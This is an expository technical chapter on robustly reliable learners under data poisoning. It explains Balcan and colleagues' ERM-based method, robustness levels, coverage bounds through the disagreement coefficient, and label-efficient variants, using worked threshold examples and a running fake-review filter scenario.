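El-Yaniv and Wiener's test of whether each label allows a perfect fit is unsafe on poisoned data. Balcan and colleagues also try each label, but they count mistakes instead of checking for a perfect fit. For two labels, 0 and 1, their learner handles an input x as follows.

1. For each label y, find ε_y, the lowest training error on S′ of any classifier in the class that gives x the label y.
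2. If ε_0 = ε_1, abstain.
3. Otherwise, output the label with the lower error and the robustness level η = max(ε_0, ε_1) − 1/m.

For example, if the best classifier for the rejected label makes 7 mistakes, the prediction is guaranteed against 6 corrupted examples.

The first step needs the best classifier that gives x a particular label y, whereas ERM finds the best classifier overall. The learner therefore adds m + 1 copies of the example (x, y) to the training set before it runs ERM. A classifier that gives x the other label makes m + 1 mistakes on the copies alone, while one that gives x the label y makes at most m mistakes in total, all on the original examples. ERM must therefore choose a classifier that gives x the label y, and it chooses one with the fewest mistakes on the original data. The learner then computes ε_y on only the m original examples. If the training software accepts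 weights, a single copy with weight m + 1 has the same effect.

ERM could still return a classifier that gives x the other label, but only if no classifier in the class gives x the label y. In that case, the other label is correct no matter how many examples the attacker corrupted, under the assumption that the target function is in the class.

If some classifier fits the whole training set perfectly, an input receives a level of 0 or more exactly when only one label for it allows a perfect fit. These are the inputs that El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner would answer, and a level of 0 carries the same guarantee as theirs, which holds only if the data are clean. The algorithm also measures how badly the rejected label fits. The same method works with three or more labels if the last step uses the second-lowest error instead of the higher one, because the guarantee has to rule out every rival label.

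### Why the guaranteed label is correct

Suppose the learner gives x the label y with a level of k/m, where k ≥ 0, and both assumptions hold. The target function labels every clean example correctly, and at most k examples in S′ are corrupted, so the target function makes at most k mistakes on S′.

Now suppose y were wrong. The target function would then be one of the classifiers that give x the rejected label. Each of those classifiers makes at least k + 1 mistakes on S′, because the learner set the level at k, one below the fewest mistakes any of them makes. But the target function makes at most k mistakes on S′, so y must be correct.

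As with clean data, if all classifiers with at most k mistakes give x the same label, the learner can rely on that label because the target function is one of those classifiers. In Balcan and colleagues' algorithm, the robustness level of x is the largest η for which all classifiers with training error at most η agree on the label of x.

No learner could safely report a higher level for this input. Let f be the best classifier for the rejected label, with k + 1 mistakes on S′. f could be the target function, because an attacker could have started from a training set labelled by f and changed the k + 1 labels that f now gets wrong. In that case y is the wrong label for x, and a guarantee of y against k + 1 corruptions would be false. A guarantee of the rejected label could also be false, because some classifier that gives x the label y makes even fewer mistakes. Blum and Saless describe the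 algorithm as pointwise optimal, meaning that it gives each input the largest level possible for any robustly reliable learner.

The learner abstains on a tie for the same reason. Suppose the best classifier for each label makes three mistakes. If the attacker corrupted three examples, either classifier could be the target function, so the learner cannot guarantee either label. The attacker cannot have corrupted fewer than three, because then no classifier in the class could be the target function.

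The proof depends on only one feature of the attack, the number of examples in S′ whose labels contradict the target function. Removing examples or adding correctly labelled ones does not increase that number. A prediction guaranteed against k corruptions is therefore correct even if the manufacturer also deleted a hundred reviews and added a hundred correctly labelled ones, as long as it introduced at most k false labels. A relabelled example counts once, so an operator using this algorithm does not need to double the budget to cover relabelling.

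This can reduce the level that the site has to require. Without the purchased collection, its budget was 1,715 examples, but 15 of those were reviews that honest employees had labelled correctly. The attacker could introduce at most 1,700 false labels, so a level of 1,700 is enough. Removing examples that contradict the rejected label can still do harm, because it lowers the robustness level and may cause the learner to abstain.

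### A worked example with thresholds

The algorithm gives more useful levels with a larger training set than the small filter has. In the small filter, even with clean data, labeling the account with 12 reviews "genuine" contradicts only one training example, the account with 9 reviews, so the correct label "fake" gets a level of 0.

Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Each classifier in the class has a threshold t, which can be any number, and gives label 1 to inputs at or above t and label 0 to inputs below it. The target function has t = 51. An attacker relabels the inputs 51, 52 and 53 as 0, corrupting 3 percent of the data. A threshold of 54 now fits all 100 examples, so a learner cannot detect the attack from the data alone.

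The test input 60.5 has true label 1. The threshold 54 gives it label 1 and makes no mistakes, so ε_1 = 0. A classifier that gives 60.5 label 0 must have a threshold above 60.5, so it also gives label 0 to the seven inputs from 54 to 60, whose training labels are 1. Therefore ε_0 = 0.07. The learner outputs label 1 with a robustness level of 0.07 − 0.01 = 0.06.

At 52.5, the true label is again 1. The threshold 54 gives this input label 0 and makes no mistakes on the training data. Giving it label 1 requires a threshold of 52.5 or below, which also gives label 1 to the input 53. The attacker relabelled 53 as 0, so this counts as one mistake and ε_1 = 0.01. The learner outputs label 0, which is wrong, with a level of 0.01 − 0.01 = 0. The guarantee at level 0 applies only if the attacker corrupted nothing, so it does not apply here, where the attacker corrupted three examples.

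| Test input | True label | Fewest mistakes with label 0 | Fewest mistakes with label 1 | Output | Robustness level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.5 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 50.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 51 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 (wrong) | 0.02 |
| 52.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 0 |
| 53.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Abstains | None |
| 54.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 60.5 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.06 |

The learner gives the inputs 50.5 and 51 the same label and the same level, so it cannot distinguish the first label, which is correct, from the second, which is wrong. No false label in this example has a level above 0.02. The attacker corrupted 3 percent of the data, so by the proof, any label with a level of 0.03 or more must be correct.

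Suppose a user demands a level of 0.05. The rejected label must then contradict at least six training examples. The nearest input above the boundary where this happens is 59, where label 0 contradicts the examples from 54 to 59. The nearest below is 48, where label 1 contradicts the examples from 48 to 53. The learner abstains on inputs strictly between 48 and 59, and every answer it gives outside that gap is correct.

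With clean data, the gap would have run from 45 to 56. The attack moved it up by three without widening it. An attacker who wanted to stop the learner from answering at 57 has succeeded, but the learner can now guarantee its answer at 46, which it could not have done with clean data. A user who underestimated the attacker and required a level of only 0.02 would accept the false label at 51.

Placing the false labels next to the target weakens the guarantee less than the first attack did. Suppose the attacker relabels 60, 61 and 62 as 0 and leaves 51, 52 and 53 alone. The best classifier that gives 60.5 label 1 still has its threshold at 51 and makes three mistakes. The best one that gives it label 0 has its threshold at 63 and contradicts the nine honest examples from 51 to 59. The learner outputs the correct label with a level of 0.08, compared with 0.06 after the first attack. False labels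 close to the target can easily win a nearest-neighbour vote, but a threshold rule that follows them must also contradict the honest examples in between. The attack also leaves evidence, because every threshold now makes at least three mistakes, so at least three examples must be corrupt if the target function is in the class.

### The cost of retraining for each input

The algorithm runs ERM twice for each test input, each time on 2m + 1 examples. The site can avoid one of these runs by first training a classifier on S′ in the usual way. The label that this classifier gives x already has the lowest possible error, so only the other label needs a new run. Blum and Saless still call the approach "generally impractical even if ERM can be implemented efficiently", because it amounts to retraining the classifier for every test input. If a run takes one minute, one machine would take almost two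 years to process the million reviews posted on the site each month.

ERM itself can also be slow. The algorithm is efficient only if the learner has an *ERM oracle*, a procedure that always finds a classifier with the fewest mistakes. For linear classifiers, a quick separation test is enough on clean data, but poisoned data may not be separable. The learner then has to find the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes, and Balcan and colleagues note that there is no efficient ERM oracle for this class in general.

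An operator cannot safely replace exact ERM with an ordinary training method that usually finds a good classifier. Suppose the best classifier for the rejected label makes three mistakes, but the training method finds only one that makes seven. The learner would report a level of six examples when the correct level is two, and three corruptions might be enough to make its label wrong. A safe level requires proof that every classifier for the rejected label makes at least a certain number of mistakes. If a solver proves that they all make at least five, the learner can report a level of four examples without finding the best one. Branch-and-bound solvers, which rule out groups of candidates as they search, maintain such a lower bound, and it remains valid if they stop early. The learner does not need a bound for the label it outputs, because the proof of correctness never uses the error for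 that label.

For some classes, the learner can do nearly all the computation in advance. There are only 101 ways to place a threshold among the 100 training inputs above, so the learner can count the mistakes for each placement once. For each position on the line, it then stores the fewest mistakes possible with a threshold at or below that position, and the fewest possible with a threshold above it. These two numbers give the label and the robustness level for any new input without retraining. Blum and Saless use a similar pair of tables, one built from left to right and the other from right to left, for classifiers on a line that switch between labels several times.

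Balcan and colleagues avoid retraining for linear classifiers in a different way. Their learner trains one classifier with a method that tolerates corrupted data. It then assigns a chosen robustness level to inputs that are far enough from the classifier's boundary but not unusually far from the centre of the data. This takes only polynomial time, but it also assumes that the inputs come from a log-concave distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that the attacker can replace only randomly chosen examples. The guarantee has a small probability of failing.

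## How many inputs can be answered, and at what cost

Before relying on its filter, the shopping site needs to know what share of reviews the filter will still answer at the required robustness level during an attack. That share is the probability that a random review falls in the robustly reliable region.

A review falls outside this region if some attack with budget η would push its level below η, even if the learner answers it using the training set it actually received.

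### Which inputs an attacker can block

Balcan and colleagues show that the robustly reliable region of their ERM-based learner is exactly the agreement region of the classifiers in the hypothesis class that differ from the target function on at most a fraction 2η of the clean sample S. No robustly reliable learner has a larger region.

To see why the learner can answer these inputs, let b = ηm be the number of examples that the attacker can corrupt. Suppose that all classifiers that differ from the target on at most 2b clean examples agree on an input x. Any classifier that makes at most b mistakes on the corrupted set S′ makes at most 2b on the clean set S, because the two sets differ in at most b examples. The target labels S perfectly, so this classifier differs from the target on at most 2b clean examples and must give x its true label. All classifiers with at most b mistakes on S′ therefore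 agree on x, so x gets a level of at least η.

No learner can do better. Suppose some classifier h′ differs from the target function h* on at most 2b clean examples and gives x the other label. The attacker relabels half of the examples on which the two differ to match h′. Each classifier now contradicts at most b labels, so either one could be the target function behind this training set. A robustly reliable learner must therefore give x a level below η, because any label with a level of η or more would break its guarantee in one of the two cases.

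One rival classifier puts at most a share 2η of the sample in doubt, as in Bshouty and colleagues' limit on the error of a fixed classifier. But the attacker can use a different rival for each input, so the share of inputs it can block may be far larger than 2η. Weakening the guarantee adds little coverage. If the guarantee may fail for a share γ of random training sets, average coverage can exceed the limit on coverage under the full guarantee by at most 2γ, apart from sampling error.

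In the threshold example, the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and the target function has t = 51. With η = 0.05 the attacker can corrupt five examples, so the relevant classifiers are the thresholds that differ from the target on at most ten clean examples. The highest, 61, gives label 0 to the inputs from 51 to 60. The lowest, just above 40, give label 1 to the inputs from 41 to 50. All of these thresholds give label 0 to inputs up to 40 and label 1 to inputs from 61 upwards, so the attacker can deny a guarantee only to inputs strictly between 40 and 61.

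To block 60.5, the attacker relabels examples 51 to 55 as 0. The threshold 61 gives 60.5 the wrong label and now contradicts only the five examples from 56 to 60, so the level drops to 0.04. To block 40.5, the attacker relabels examples 46 to 50 as 1. The attacker cannot block both, because each attack uses all five corruptions. On any one training set, the learner therefore answers some of the inputs between 40 and 61, but the operator cannot know in advance which ones.

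### From the sample to new inputs

So far, the distance between two classifiers has been the share of the clean sample on which they differ. Predicting coverage requires the share of all inputs on which they differ, which a random sample estimates with some error ε. Balcan and colleagues show that a constant multiple of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² training examples is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robustly reliable region then contains every input on which all classifiers within distance 2η + ε of the target agree. With the same probability, it contains no input on which classifiers within distance 2η − ε of the target disagree.

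When η is small, fewer examples are enough, on the order of (η + ε)(d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε². Balcan and colleagues prove this for a learner that chooses which labels to request, but the proof concerns the same set of classifiers. For d = 9, η = 1 percent, ε = 0.1 percent and δ = 1 percent, the earlier formula gives about 14 million examples and this one about 730,000. The proofs don't specify the constant factors, which could change both figures considerably.

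### The disagreement coefficient

A standard quantity from active learning, the study of learners that choose which examples to have labelled, turns distances between classifiers into coverage. Let P(r) be the share of inputs on which at least two classifiers within distance r of the target disagree. The *disagreement coefficient*, written θ, is the largest value of P(r)/r over all distances r above a chosen minimum. If that minimum is below 2η + ε, the attacker can block at most a share θ(2η + ε) of inputs, so

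coverage ≥ 1 − θ(2η + ε).

Hanneke (2011) computes the coefficient for several classes in *Rates of convergence in active learning*. For thresholds on inputs spread evenly over an interval, it is 2, because a threshold can move a distance r to either side of the target. With η = 5 percent and a small ε, the coverage bound is about 80 percent. The example with 100 training inputs gives 79 percent instead, because its inputs are one unit apart and the attacker gains the space between two of them.

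The coefficient is different for intervals. If the positive inputs form an interval that holds a share p of evenly spread data, it is the larger of 1/p and 4. Suppose fake reviews form such an interval with p = 1.5 percent, and the attacker can corrupt a share η = 1 percent of the data. A classifier that labels all of these fakes genuine and marks a tiny interval somewhere else as fake differs from the target on just over 1.5 percent of inputs. Because this is within 2η = 2 percent and the tiny interval could be anywhere, the attacker can block every input, and coverage is zero. An operator whose positive class is rare should compare that class's share of the data with 2η before building anything.

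The coefficient can also make coverage look worse than it is, because it uses the worst ratio over all distances. For p = 10 percent, the coefficient is 10, so the bound on the blocked share is 20 percent when η = 1 percent. The disagreement region at distance 2η covers only 8 percent of inputs, 2 percent on each side of both ends of the interval. An operator that can compute P(2η + ε) directly should use that figure instead.

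### Coverage of linear classifiers

For linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin, with d features and data spread evenly in all directions, Hanneke gives a coefficient between (π/4)√d and π√d. The VC dimension of this class is also d. Balcan and colleagues use the upper value to obtain

coverage ≥ 1 − π√d(2η + ε).

The coefficient grows with √d because a random point on a unit sphere in d dimensions typically lies about 1/√d from any given boundary through the centre. With more features, points lie closer to the boundary, so a slight tilt passes over more of them.

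For evenly spread data, the geometry also gives the blocked share directly. Two boundaries at an angle a differ on a share a/π of inputs, so the classifiers within distance r of the target are those tilted from it by at most πr. These classifiers disagree on exactly the inputs whose direction lies within an angle πr of the true boundary. The table compares the two calculations for η = 1 percent and ε = 0.1 percent.

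| Features d | Coverage guaranteed by the bound | Coverage from the exact region |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 80% | 86% |
| 100 | 34% | 51% |
| 1,000 | Nothing | 4% |

At 230 features, the bound no longer guarantees any coverage. The exact calculation gives higher coverage, but with 1,000 features almost no inputs can be answered, and no better learner could change that. Even at distance 2η − ε, the agreement region holds only about 6 percent of inputs. To guarantee 80 percent coverage with 1,000 features, the bound requires η to be about 0.1 percent or less.

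The same formula can help the site decide whether to keep the data from open accounts. Suppose its filter were a linear classifier with nine evenly spread features. With the open accounts included, the attacker could corrupt 1,715 of 90,000 examples, so 2η is 3.8 percent and the blocked share is at most 36 percent, before adding sampling error. With only staff labels and verified buyers, the attacker could corrupt 215 of 40,000 examples, which lowers the blocked share to at most 10 percent. Dropping the open accounts would therefore let the site answer more reviews, even though it discards more than half the data. Using only staff labels would make η smaller still, but with just 5,000 examples, the sampling error ε would likely be larger than 2η.

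Real data are rarely spread evenly, but some departures from an even spread raise the coefficient only by a limited amount. Hanneke shows that if one distribution gives every set of inputs between half and twice the probability that another gives it, their coefficients differ by a factor of at most four. For nine features, a fourfold increase would cut the guaranteed coverage from 80 to about 21 percent. For log-concave distributions, such as Gaussians, that are centred and have the same spread in every direction, *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) gives a coefficient of order √d·log(1/ε), which is nearly the same growth as for evenly spread data.

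Heavy tails can be much worse. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) studies centred, equally spread distributions with progressively heavier tails. Past a certain point, the worst-case coefficient for n features grows as ε^(−(n−2)/n), and the share that the attacker can block shrinks only as r^(2/n). With ten features, cutting the attacker's budget tenfold then reduces the worst-case blocked share by a factor of only about 1.6. For still heavier tails, the coefficient grows as 1/ε, and a smaller budget may not reduce the worst-case share at all. A few extremely distant points can bring the average to the origin while nearly all the data lie to one side. A boundary through the origin can then cut a thin cap off the edge of the data in many places, and each cap is a group of inputs that the attacker can block.

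Coverage also depends on which inputs arrive after training. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) adapts the coefficient by measuring distance on the training distribution and disagreement on the test distribution. In one example, training inputs are spread evenly from −½ to ½ and test inputs from −1 to 1, with the true threshold at 0. The coefficient falls from 2 to 1 because a smaller share of test inputs lies near the threshold. If the test inputs were instead spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.1, the coefficient would rise to 10. The kettle manufacturer has a reason to write reviews that look borderline, and coverage may be far lower on those than on ordinary reviews.

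### Estimating coverage from the corrupted data

These calculations all depend on the target function or the clean sample, and the operator has neither. Balcan and colleagues therefore give a test that uses only the corrupted set S′. An input belongs to the robustly reliable region for η if all classifiers with error at most 3η on S′ agree on it.

A classifier that differs from the target on at most 2b examples in the clean set S makes at most 2b mistakes there. Corrupting b examples adds at most b mistakes, so the classifier makes at most 3b on the corrupted set S′. Therefore, if all classifiers with at most 3b mistakes on S′ agree on an input, so do all classifiers that differ from the target on at most 2b examples in S.

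The learner outputs the largest error level at which all classifiers agree, and a review passes if this level is at least 3η. To estimate the share of reviews that pass, the operator can run the learner on a random sample of recent reviews, which need no labels. With 10,000 reviews, the estimate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true share, with 95 percent confidence. At one minute per training run, this takes a single machine about a week.

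In the threshold example, suppose the attacker has relabelled 51, 52 and 53 as 0 and the operator tests for η = 0.05. An input passes if the rejected label contradicts at least 16 examples. Inputs up to 38 and from 69 upwards pass, which leaves a gap between them. An attacker could actually block only the inputs between 40 and 61, so the test overestimates the width of the gap by about half.

The test passes at least those inputs on which all classifiers within 4η of the target agree, because a classifier with at most 3b mistakes on S′ makes at most 4b on S. For the linear classifiers with nine features, η = 1 percent and ε = 0.1 percent, at least 61 percent of inputs pass, whereas the formula for the region itself guarantees 80 percent.

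Counting the reviews with a level of at least η would show how many the learner can answer on its current training set. The test with 3η also covers what the attacker could do with another chance. Balcan and colleagues give the example of federated learning, in which many computers train a model together on data that each holds. An attacker that controls some of the computers may be able to make the training run again with different corruptions. If too few inputs pass the test, the operator can collect more data or secure more of the computers before deploying the system.

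### A faster learner for linear classifiers

The ERM-based learner needs an exact solver, and no efficient one exists for linear classifiers in general. Balcan and colleagues avoid this problem for log-concave data by assuming the weaker attacker of the malicious noise model, which controls only a randomly chosen share η of the examples. The other examples remain an uncorrupted random sample, so the model roughly describes a manufacturer that can add reviews but cannot remove other people's.

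The learner starts with a method by Awasthi, Balcan and Long that finds a good linear classifier despite such noise. It begins with a rough boundary, less than a right angle away from the true one, and improves it in rounds:

1. Collect training points in a narrow band around the current boundary.
2. Give each point a weight between 0 and 1. Keep nearly all of the total weight, but require the weighted points to have limited spread in every direction close to the one perpendicular to the boundary.
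3. Find a nearby boundary that fits the weighted points well, then repeat with a narrower band.

Points far from the boundary already get the right label, so the rounds concentrate on a band around it, where labels are still in doubt. The weights limit the influence of outliers. A small number of planted points can move the boundary far only if they lie far out in some direction, and such points exceed the limit on spread unless their weights are low. Honest points from a log-concave distribution satisfy the limit, so suitable weights always exist. The classifier's error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches about C₀η, for some constant C₀. It cannot shrink indefinitely, because the attacker can put all its points inside the band, where their share grows as the band narrows.

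Balcan and colleagues had to change one detail of the original method, which labels a random selection of the points in the band. An attacker that sees the selection could corrupt exactly those points, so the new version uses every point in the band. It needs more labels, though still a polynomial number, and with high probability it succeeds against all possible corruptions at once.

The learner next works out where the fitted boundary could be wrong. In log-concave data, two linear classifiers that differ on a share C₀η of inputs have boundaries at an angle of at most C₁η, for another constant C₁, so the target's boundary is within that angle of the fitted one. Tilting a boundary by this angle changes an input's distance from it by at most C₁η times the input's distance from the origin. If an input is less than α√d from the origin and at least C₁αη√d from the fitted boundary, the target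 must give it the same label as the fitted classifier. The learner answers such inputs with a robustness level of η and abstains on all others. Each answer takes a few multiplications and no retraining.

The learner abstains on inputs longer than α√d and on inputs in a band around its fitted boundary. A larger α admits longer inputs but widens the band. In log-concave data, at most a share e^(1−α) of inputs are longer than α√d, and the share inside the band is at most proportional to its width. With α = ln(1/(√d·η)), the long inputs make up a share of order √d·η, and the band contains a share of order α√d·η. No matter how the attacker shifts the fitted boundary, any input at least twice the required distance from the true boundary stays outside the band. The unanswered share is therefore of order √d·η, up to a logarithmic factor.

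With 100 features and η = 0.1 percent, √d·η is 1 percent, but the logarithm and the constants multiply this figure. The proof does not give values for the constants, and an operator needs a value for C₁ to draw the band. The operator must also rescale the features so that the data are centred and equally spread, but the attacker may have corrupted the data used to estimate the scale. The result shows that reliable answers do not require an exact ERM solver, but an engineer could not yet implement the guarantee from the theorem alone. Gao and colleagues had already found that a similar share of inputs went unanswered for evenly spread data, but their algorithm was slow and certified only stability.

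No learner can improve much on this coverage. Balcan and colleagues prove that average coverage under malicious noise cannot exceed the share of inputs on which all classifiers within η/(1 − η) of the target agree, apart from sampling error and the small probability that the guarantee fails. This distance is also Kearns and Li's limit on error, and the proof uses the same balance between honest and false labels.

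For η = 1 percent, this distance is about 1 percent against the random attacker and 2 percent against an attacker that chooses which examples to corrupt. With nine evenly spread features, any learner must then leave about 7 percent of inputs unanswered against the first attacker and about 14 percent against the second. The fast learner's distance also grows in proportion to η, so it is within a constant factor of the limit, apart from the logarithm in the learner's coverage.

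### Paying for fewer labels

The learners described so far use a label for every training example, which is expensive if employees have to supply the labels. For clean data, Hanneke describes a method by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner that goes through unlabelled examples one at a time. It collects a label only if two classifiers that fit all the labels so far disagree on the example, because otherwise the label would add nothing.

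Balcan and colleagues adapt this method to poisoned data by allowing mistakes. The operator chooses η in advance, and the learner keeps every classifier that has made at most ηm mistakes on the labels requested so far. It requests a new label only where the remaining classifiers disagree. After going through all m examples, it answers the inputs on which the remaining classifiers agree, giving each answer a level of η, and abstains on the rest.

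Suppose the learner applies this to thresholds with a budget of five mistakes, and has received six labels of 1 for inputs below 70. Any threshold above 70 would contradict all six labels, which exceeds the budget, so the learner rules it out. The learner does not need to ask about later inputs above 70, because every remaining threshold labels them 1.

If the attacker stayed within budget, the target function makes at most ηm mistakes on the whole corrupted set, so the learner never discards it, and every answer on which the remaining classifiers agree is correct. Leaving some labels unrequested does not reduce coverage. If a classifier remains at the end, the learner has requested the label of every example on which that classifier differs from the target. The classifier disagrees with at most ηm of those labels, and the attacker corrupted at most ηm examples, so the classifier and the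 target differ on at most 2ηm clean examples. The learner therefore answers every input that the ERM-based learner can guarantee with all the labels. However, this learner gives every answer the same level, so the operator cannot compare its predictions with several budgets afterwards.

The learner requests on the order of θηm + θd labels, up to logarithmic factors. At the start, it must request nearly every label, because the attacker may have corrupted the first ηm examples the learner asks about. After t examples, the surviving classifiers lie within a distance of roughly (4ηm + d)/t of the target, so the learner requests the label of the next uncorrupted example with probability at most θ times that distance. Summing these probabilities over all m examples gives the formula, including one of its logarithmic factors.

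For a million examples, nine evenly spread features and η = 0.1 percent, θηm + θd is about 9,500, or 1 percent of the labels. This leaves out the logarithms and constants, which are large in the proof. With them, the guaranteed maximum number of label requests exceeds a million, so the theorem does not prove any saving in labels for these numbers, although the learner may well need far fewer in practice. The learner answers most inputs and requests few labels when the product θη is small, and both guarantees weaken as θη grows.

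If the attacker cannot see the learner's random choices, the number of labels need not grow with m. Balcan and colleagues draw examples at random from the corrupted pool and pass them to an existing active learner that tolerates noise. It requests on the order of θ((η + ε)/ε)²d labels, up to logarithmic factors. But the proof guarantees answers only where all classifiers within 5η + 3ε of the target agree, instead of within 2η + ε. With nine features, η = 1 percent and ε = 0.1 percent, the coverage bound falls from 80 to 50 percent. Raising ε to 1 percent cuts the factor ((η + ε)/ε)² from 121 to 4 but lowers the bound to about 25 percent.

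## When the labels are noisy, the class is wrong or the budget is exceeded

A robustness level guarantees a prediction only if the target function is in the hypothesis class and the attacker corrupted no more of the data than the level allows. A single honest user who posts twelve reviews in one day puts the small filter's target function outside its hypothesis class.

### A learner that tolerates honest errors

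Balcan and colleagues extend their learner to clean data that no classifier in the class fits perfectly. The operator supplies a number ν, the error allowed to the best classifier on the clean data. When this ν-tolerant learner gives an input x the label y with level η, the guarantee is:

> If the attacker corrupted at most a fraction η of S to produce S′, then every classifier in the class with error at most ν on S gives x the label y.

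A classifier with error at most ν on the clean data has error at most η + ν on the corrupted data. The learner therefore subtracts ν from the level it would otherwise report, and abstains if the result is negative. In the threshold example with three relabelled inputs, ν = 0.02 lowers the level at 60.5 from 0.06 to 0.04. For a user who requires a level of 0.05, the range with no answer widens from 48–59 to 46–61.

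The value of this guarantee depends on where the honest errors come from. If the true rule is a threshold and the errors are slips by tired employees, the true rule has error at most ν on the clean data, so the guaranteed label is still the true one.

Real exceptions to the rule are worse. Suppose nobody attacks, but the inputs from 70 to 71 truly have label 0, while the rest follow the threshold at 51. That threshold makes only two mistakes, while any threshold that gives 70.5 the label 0 makes at least 19. With ν = 0.02, the learner outputs label 1 for 70.5 with a level of 0.16. This label is wrong, even though every threshold with error at most ν gives it.

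There is still a limit on how often this happens. If a threshold with error at most ν on the clean data also mislabels only 2 percent of all reviews, the learner's guaranteed answers match that threshold and are wrong on at most 2 percent of all reviews. An attacker who stays within budget cannot raise that share by changing the training data, but can write a review that the threshold mislabels. An attacker can do much more damage when the learner cannot abstain. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) recounts that, on noisy data, an attacker can push the error of any such deterministic learner close to 1, even with a small η.

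### What noise costs in coverage

For noisy data, Balcan and colleagues show that the robustly reliable region is exactly the agreement region of the classifiers with error at most 2η + ν on the clean sample. The attacker can remove at most ηm of a classifier's mistakes, so any classifier with error at most η + ν on the corrupted sample has error at most 2η + ν on the clean sample.

No ν-tolerant learner can have a larger region, for much the same reason as in the realizable case. Let h* be a classifier with error at most ν, and suppose another classifier h₁, with error at most 2η + ν, gives x a different label. Relabelling up to 2ηm of the examples that h₁ gets wrong and h* gets right would bring the error of h₁ down to ν. If the attacker relabels half of them, either classifier could have had error at most ν on the clean data, so the learner would have to give x both labels.

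Classifiers with error at most 2η + ν lie within distance 2η + 2ν of h*. The middle column below shows the resulting coverage for linear classifiers with nine evenly spread features, η = 1 percent and a sampling error of 0.1 percent. The right-hand column is for the case where honest errors flip each label independently with probability ν.

| Honest error ν | Coverage, errors anywhere | Coverage, errors at random |
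|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 86% |
| 1% | at least 72% | 85% |
| 2% | at least 60% | 85% |
| 5% | at least 29% | 84% |

Random label errors do little harm because they hardly help any wrong classifier. If each label is flipped with probability ν, a classifier that differs from h* on a share r of inputs has error ν + (1 − 2ν)r, which exceeds the error of h* by nearly r when ν is small. Even without an attacker, label errors that cluster near the decision boundary can give a wrong classifier as low an error as the best one.

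### Where ν comes from

The learner cannot determine ν from the corrupted data. If the best classifier has error e on S′, the best error on the clean data could be anything from e − η to e + η. A cautious operator can set ν = e + η, which is never below the best error on the clean data. The learner then has to check agreement among classifiers with error up to e + 2η. At 60.5, where e = 0, this halves the level from 0.06 to 0.03.

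Trusted labels allow a smaller tolerance ν. Suppose the shopping site fits a threshold to half of its 5,000 staff labels and finds that the threshold mislabels 50 of the other 2,500. With 95 percent confidence, the threshold's true error is below about 2.5 percent, and the best threshold's error is no higher. Balcan and colleagues double the error figure before using it as ν, because a random training set may contain more errors than average. If the best classifier has a true error of ν*, the tolerance is 2ν* and there is enough data, their learner answers nearly all inputs on which all classifiers with overall error up to 2η + 3ν* agree.

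Some assumptions about label noise can be tested. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, 2025) gives an efficient test for linear classifiers on Gaussian inputs, where each label may flip with a probability below one half that depends on the input. If the data pass, the learner outputs a classifier with a certificate that it is near the best possible. The test must accept data that follow the assumption, but it may also accept other data, provided the certificate holds. Testing can be much harder than learning. When every label is a coin flip, there is nothing to learn because no classifier beats guessing, yet a valid test needs more than polynomial time. The certificate also covers only overall error, so it does not guarantee that the prediction for the kettle review is correct.

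### The one visible sign

If the assumptions hold, some classifier in the class has error at most η + ν on the corrupted data. The operator can check this by running ERM once, without any test input. If the lowest error exceeds η + ν, the class is wrong, the honest errors exceed ν, or the attacker exceeded the budget, but the training set does not show which.

The learner as described does not check whether the lowest error is too high for its assumptions to hold. Suppose the lowest error is 0.10 for label 0 and 0.15 for label 1. The learner outputs label 0 with a level of 0.14, and an operator who expects at most 5 percent corruption may think this leaves a comfortable margin. But with ν = 0 and 5 percent corruption, the target function would have an error of at most 0.05, so no classifier in the class could be the target and the guarantee is vacuous. The check, like the levels, requires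 an exact solver or a proven lower bound on the error.

### Failures that leave no sign

The attack on 51, 52 and 53 left data that a threshold of 54 fits perfectly, so a user who allowed for only 2 percent corruption would see no warning.

An attacker can succeed by exceeding the budget only slightly. Suppose the operator allows for five corruptions and the attacker relabels the six inputs from 56 to 61 as 0. A threshold just above 61 now contradicts only the five honest examples from 51 to 55, while every threshold that gives 60.5 its true label contradicts at least six examples. The learner therefore outputs the wrong label at a level of 0.05, which is exactly the level the operator requires. The lowest error is also 0.05, so the visible sign does not appear, although an operator who expected few honest errors might wonder why the best fit uses the whole budget. With 16 corruptions, the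 attacker can remove that clue too by relabeling every input from 51 to 66. A threshold then fits the data perfectly, and the learner still gives 60.5 the wrong label at a level of 0.05.

When only the budget assumption fails, labels with high enough levels are still correct. If the attacker corrupted 6 percent of the data, for example, every label with a level of 0.06 or more is correct. When the class is wrong, no level guarantees a correct label. Suppose the exception to the rule covers only the inputs from 70.2 to 70.8, between two training examples. A threshold then fits the clean data perfectly, and the learner gives 70.5 the wrong label with a level of 0.19. A larger class could include such exceptions, but more classifiers would then disagree, a difficulty Blum and Saless raise for flexible classes.

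### When someone alters the test input

The kettle manufacturer may also change the input that the filter classifies, for instance by posting fewer reviews a day from the same account. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* studies this attack when the training data is clean. The attacker knows the trained classifier and moves an input x to a nearby z. The learner receives only z, and outputs a label and a *reliability radius*. The label is correct if the target function is in the class and the attacker moved the input by less than the radius.

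Changing an input can change its true label, so "correct" now needs a definition. For example, a busy account might cut back to three reviews a day. If the true rule is a threshold on daily reviews, the account has become genuine. If the operator wants to catch the person behind the account, the right answer is still "fake". The paper defines four versions of success and finds the largest possible region for each.

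| The answer must match | Where a learner can guarantee it |
|---|---|
| The true label of z | The whole agreement region, for any radius |
| The true label of z, counting only moves that keep the label | The same region |
| The true label of x | Inputs whose whole surrounding ball, out to the radius, lies in the agreement region with one label |
| The true label of x, when only people with an unfavourable label alter their inputs | As in the row above for favourable answers; the whole agreement region for unfavourable ones |

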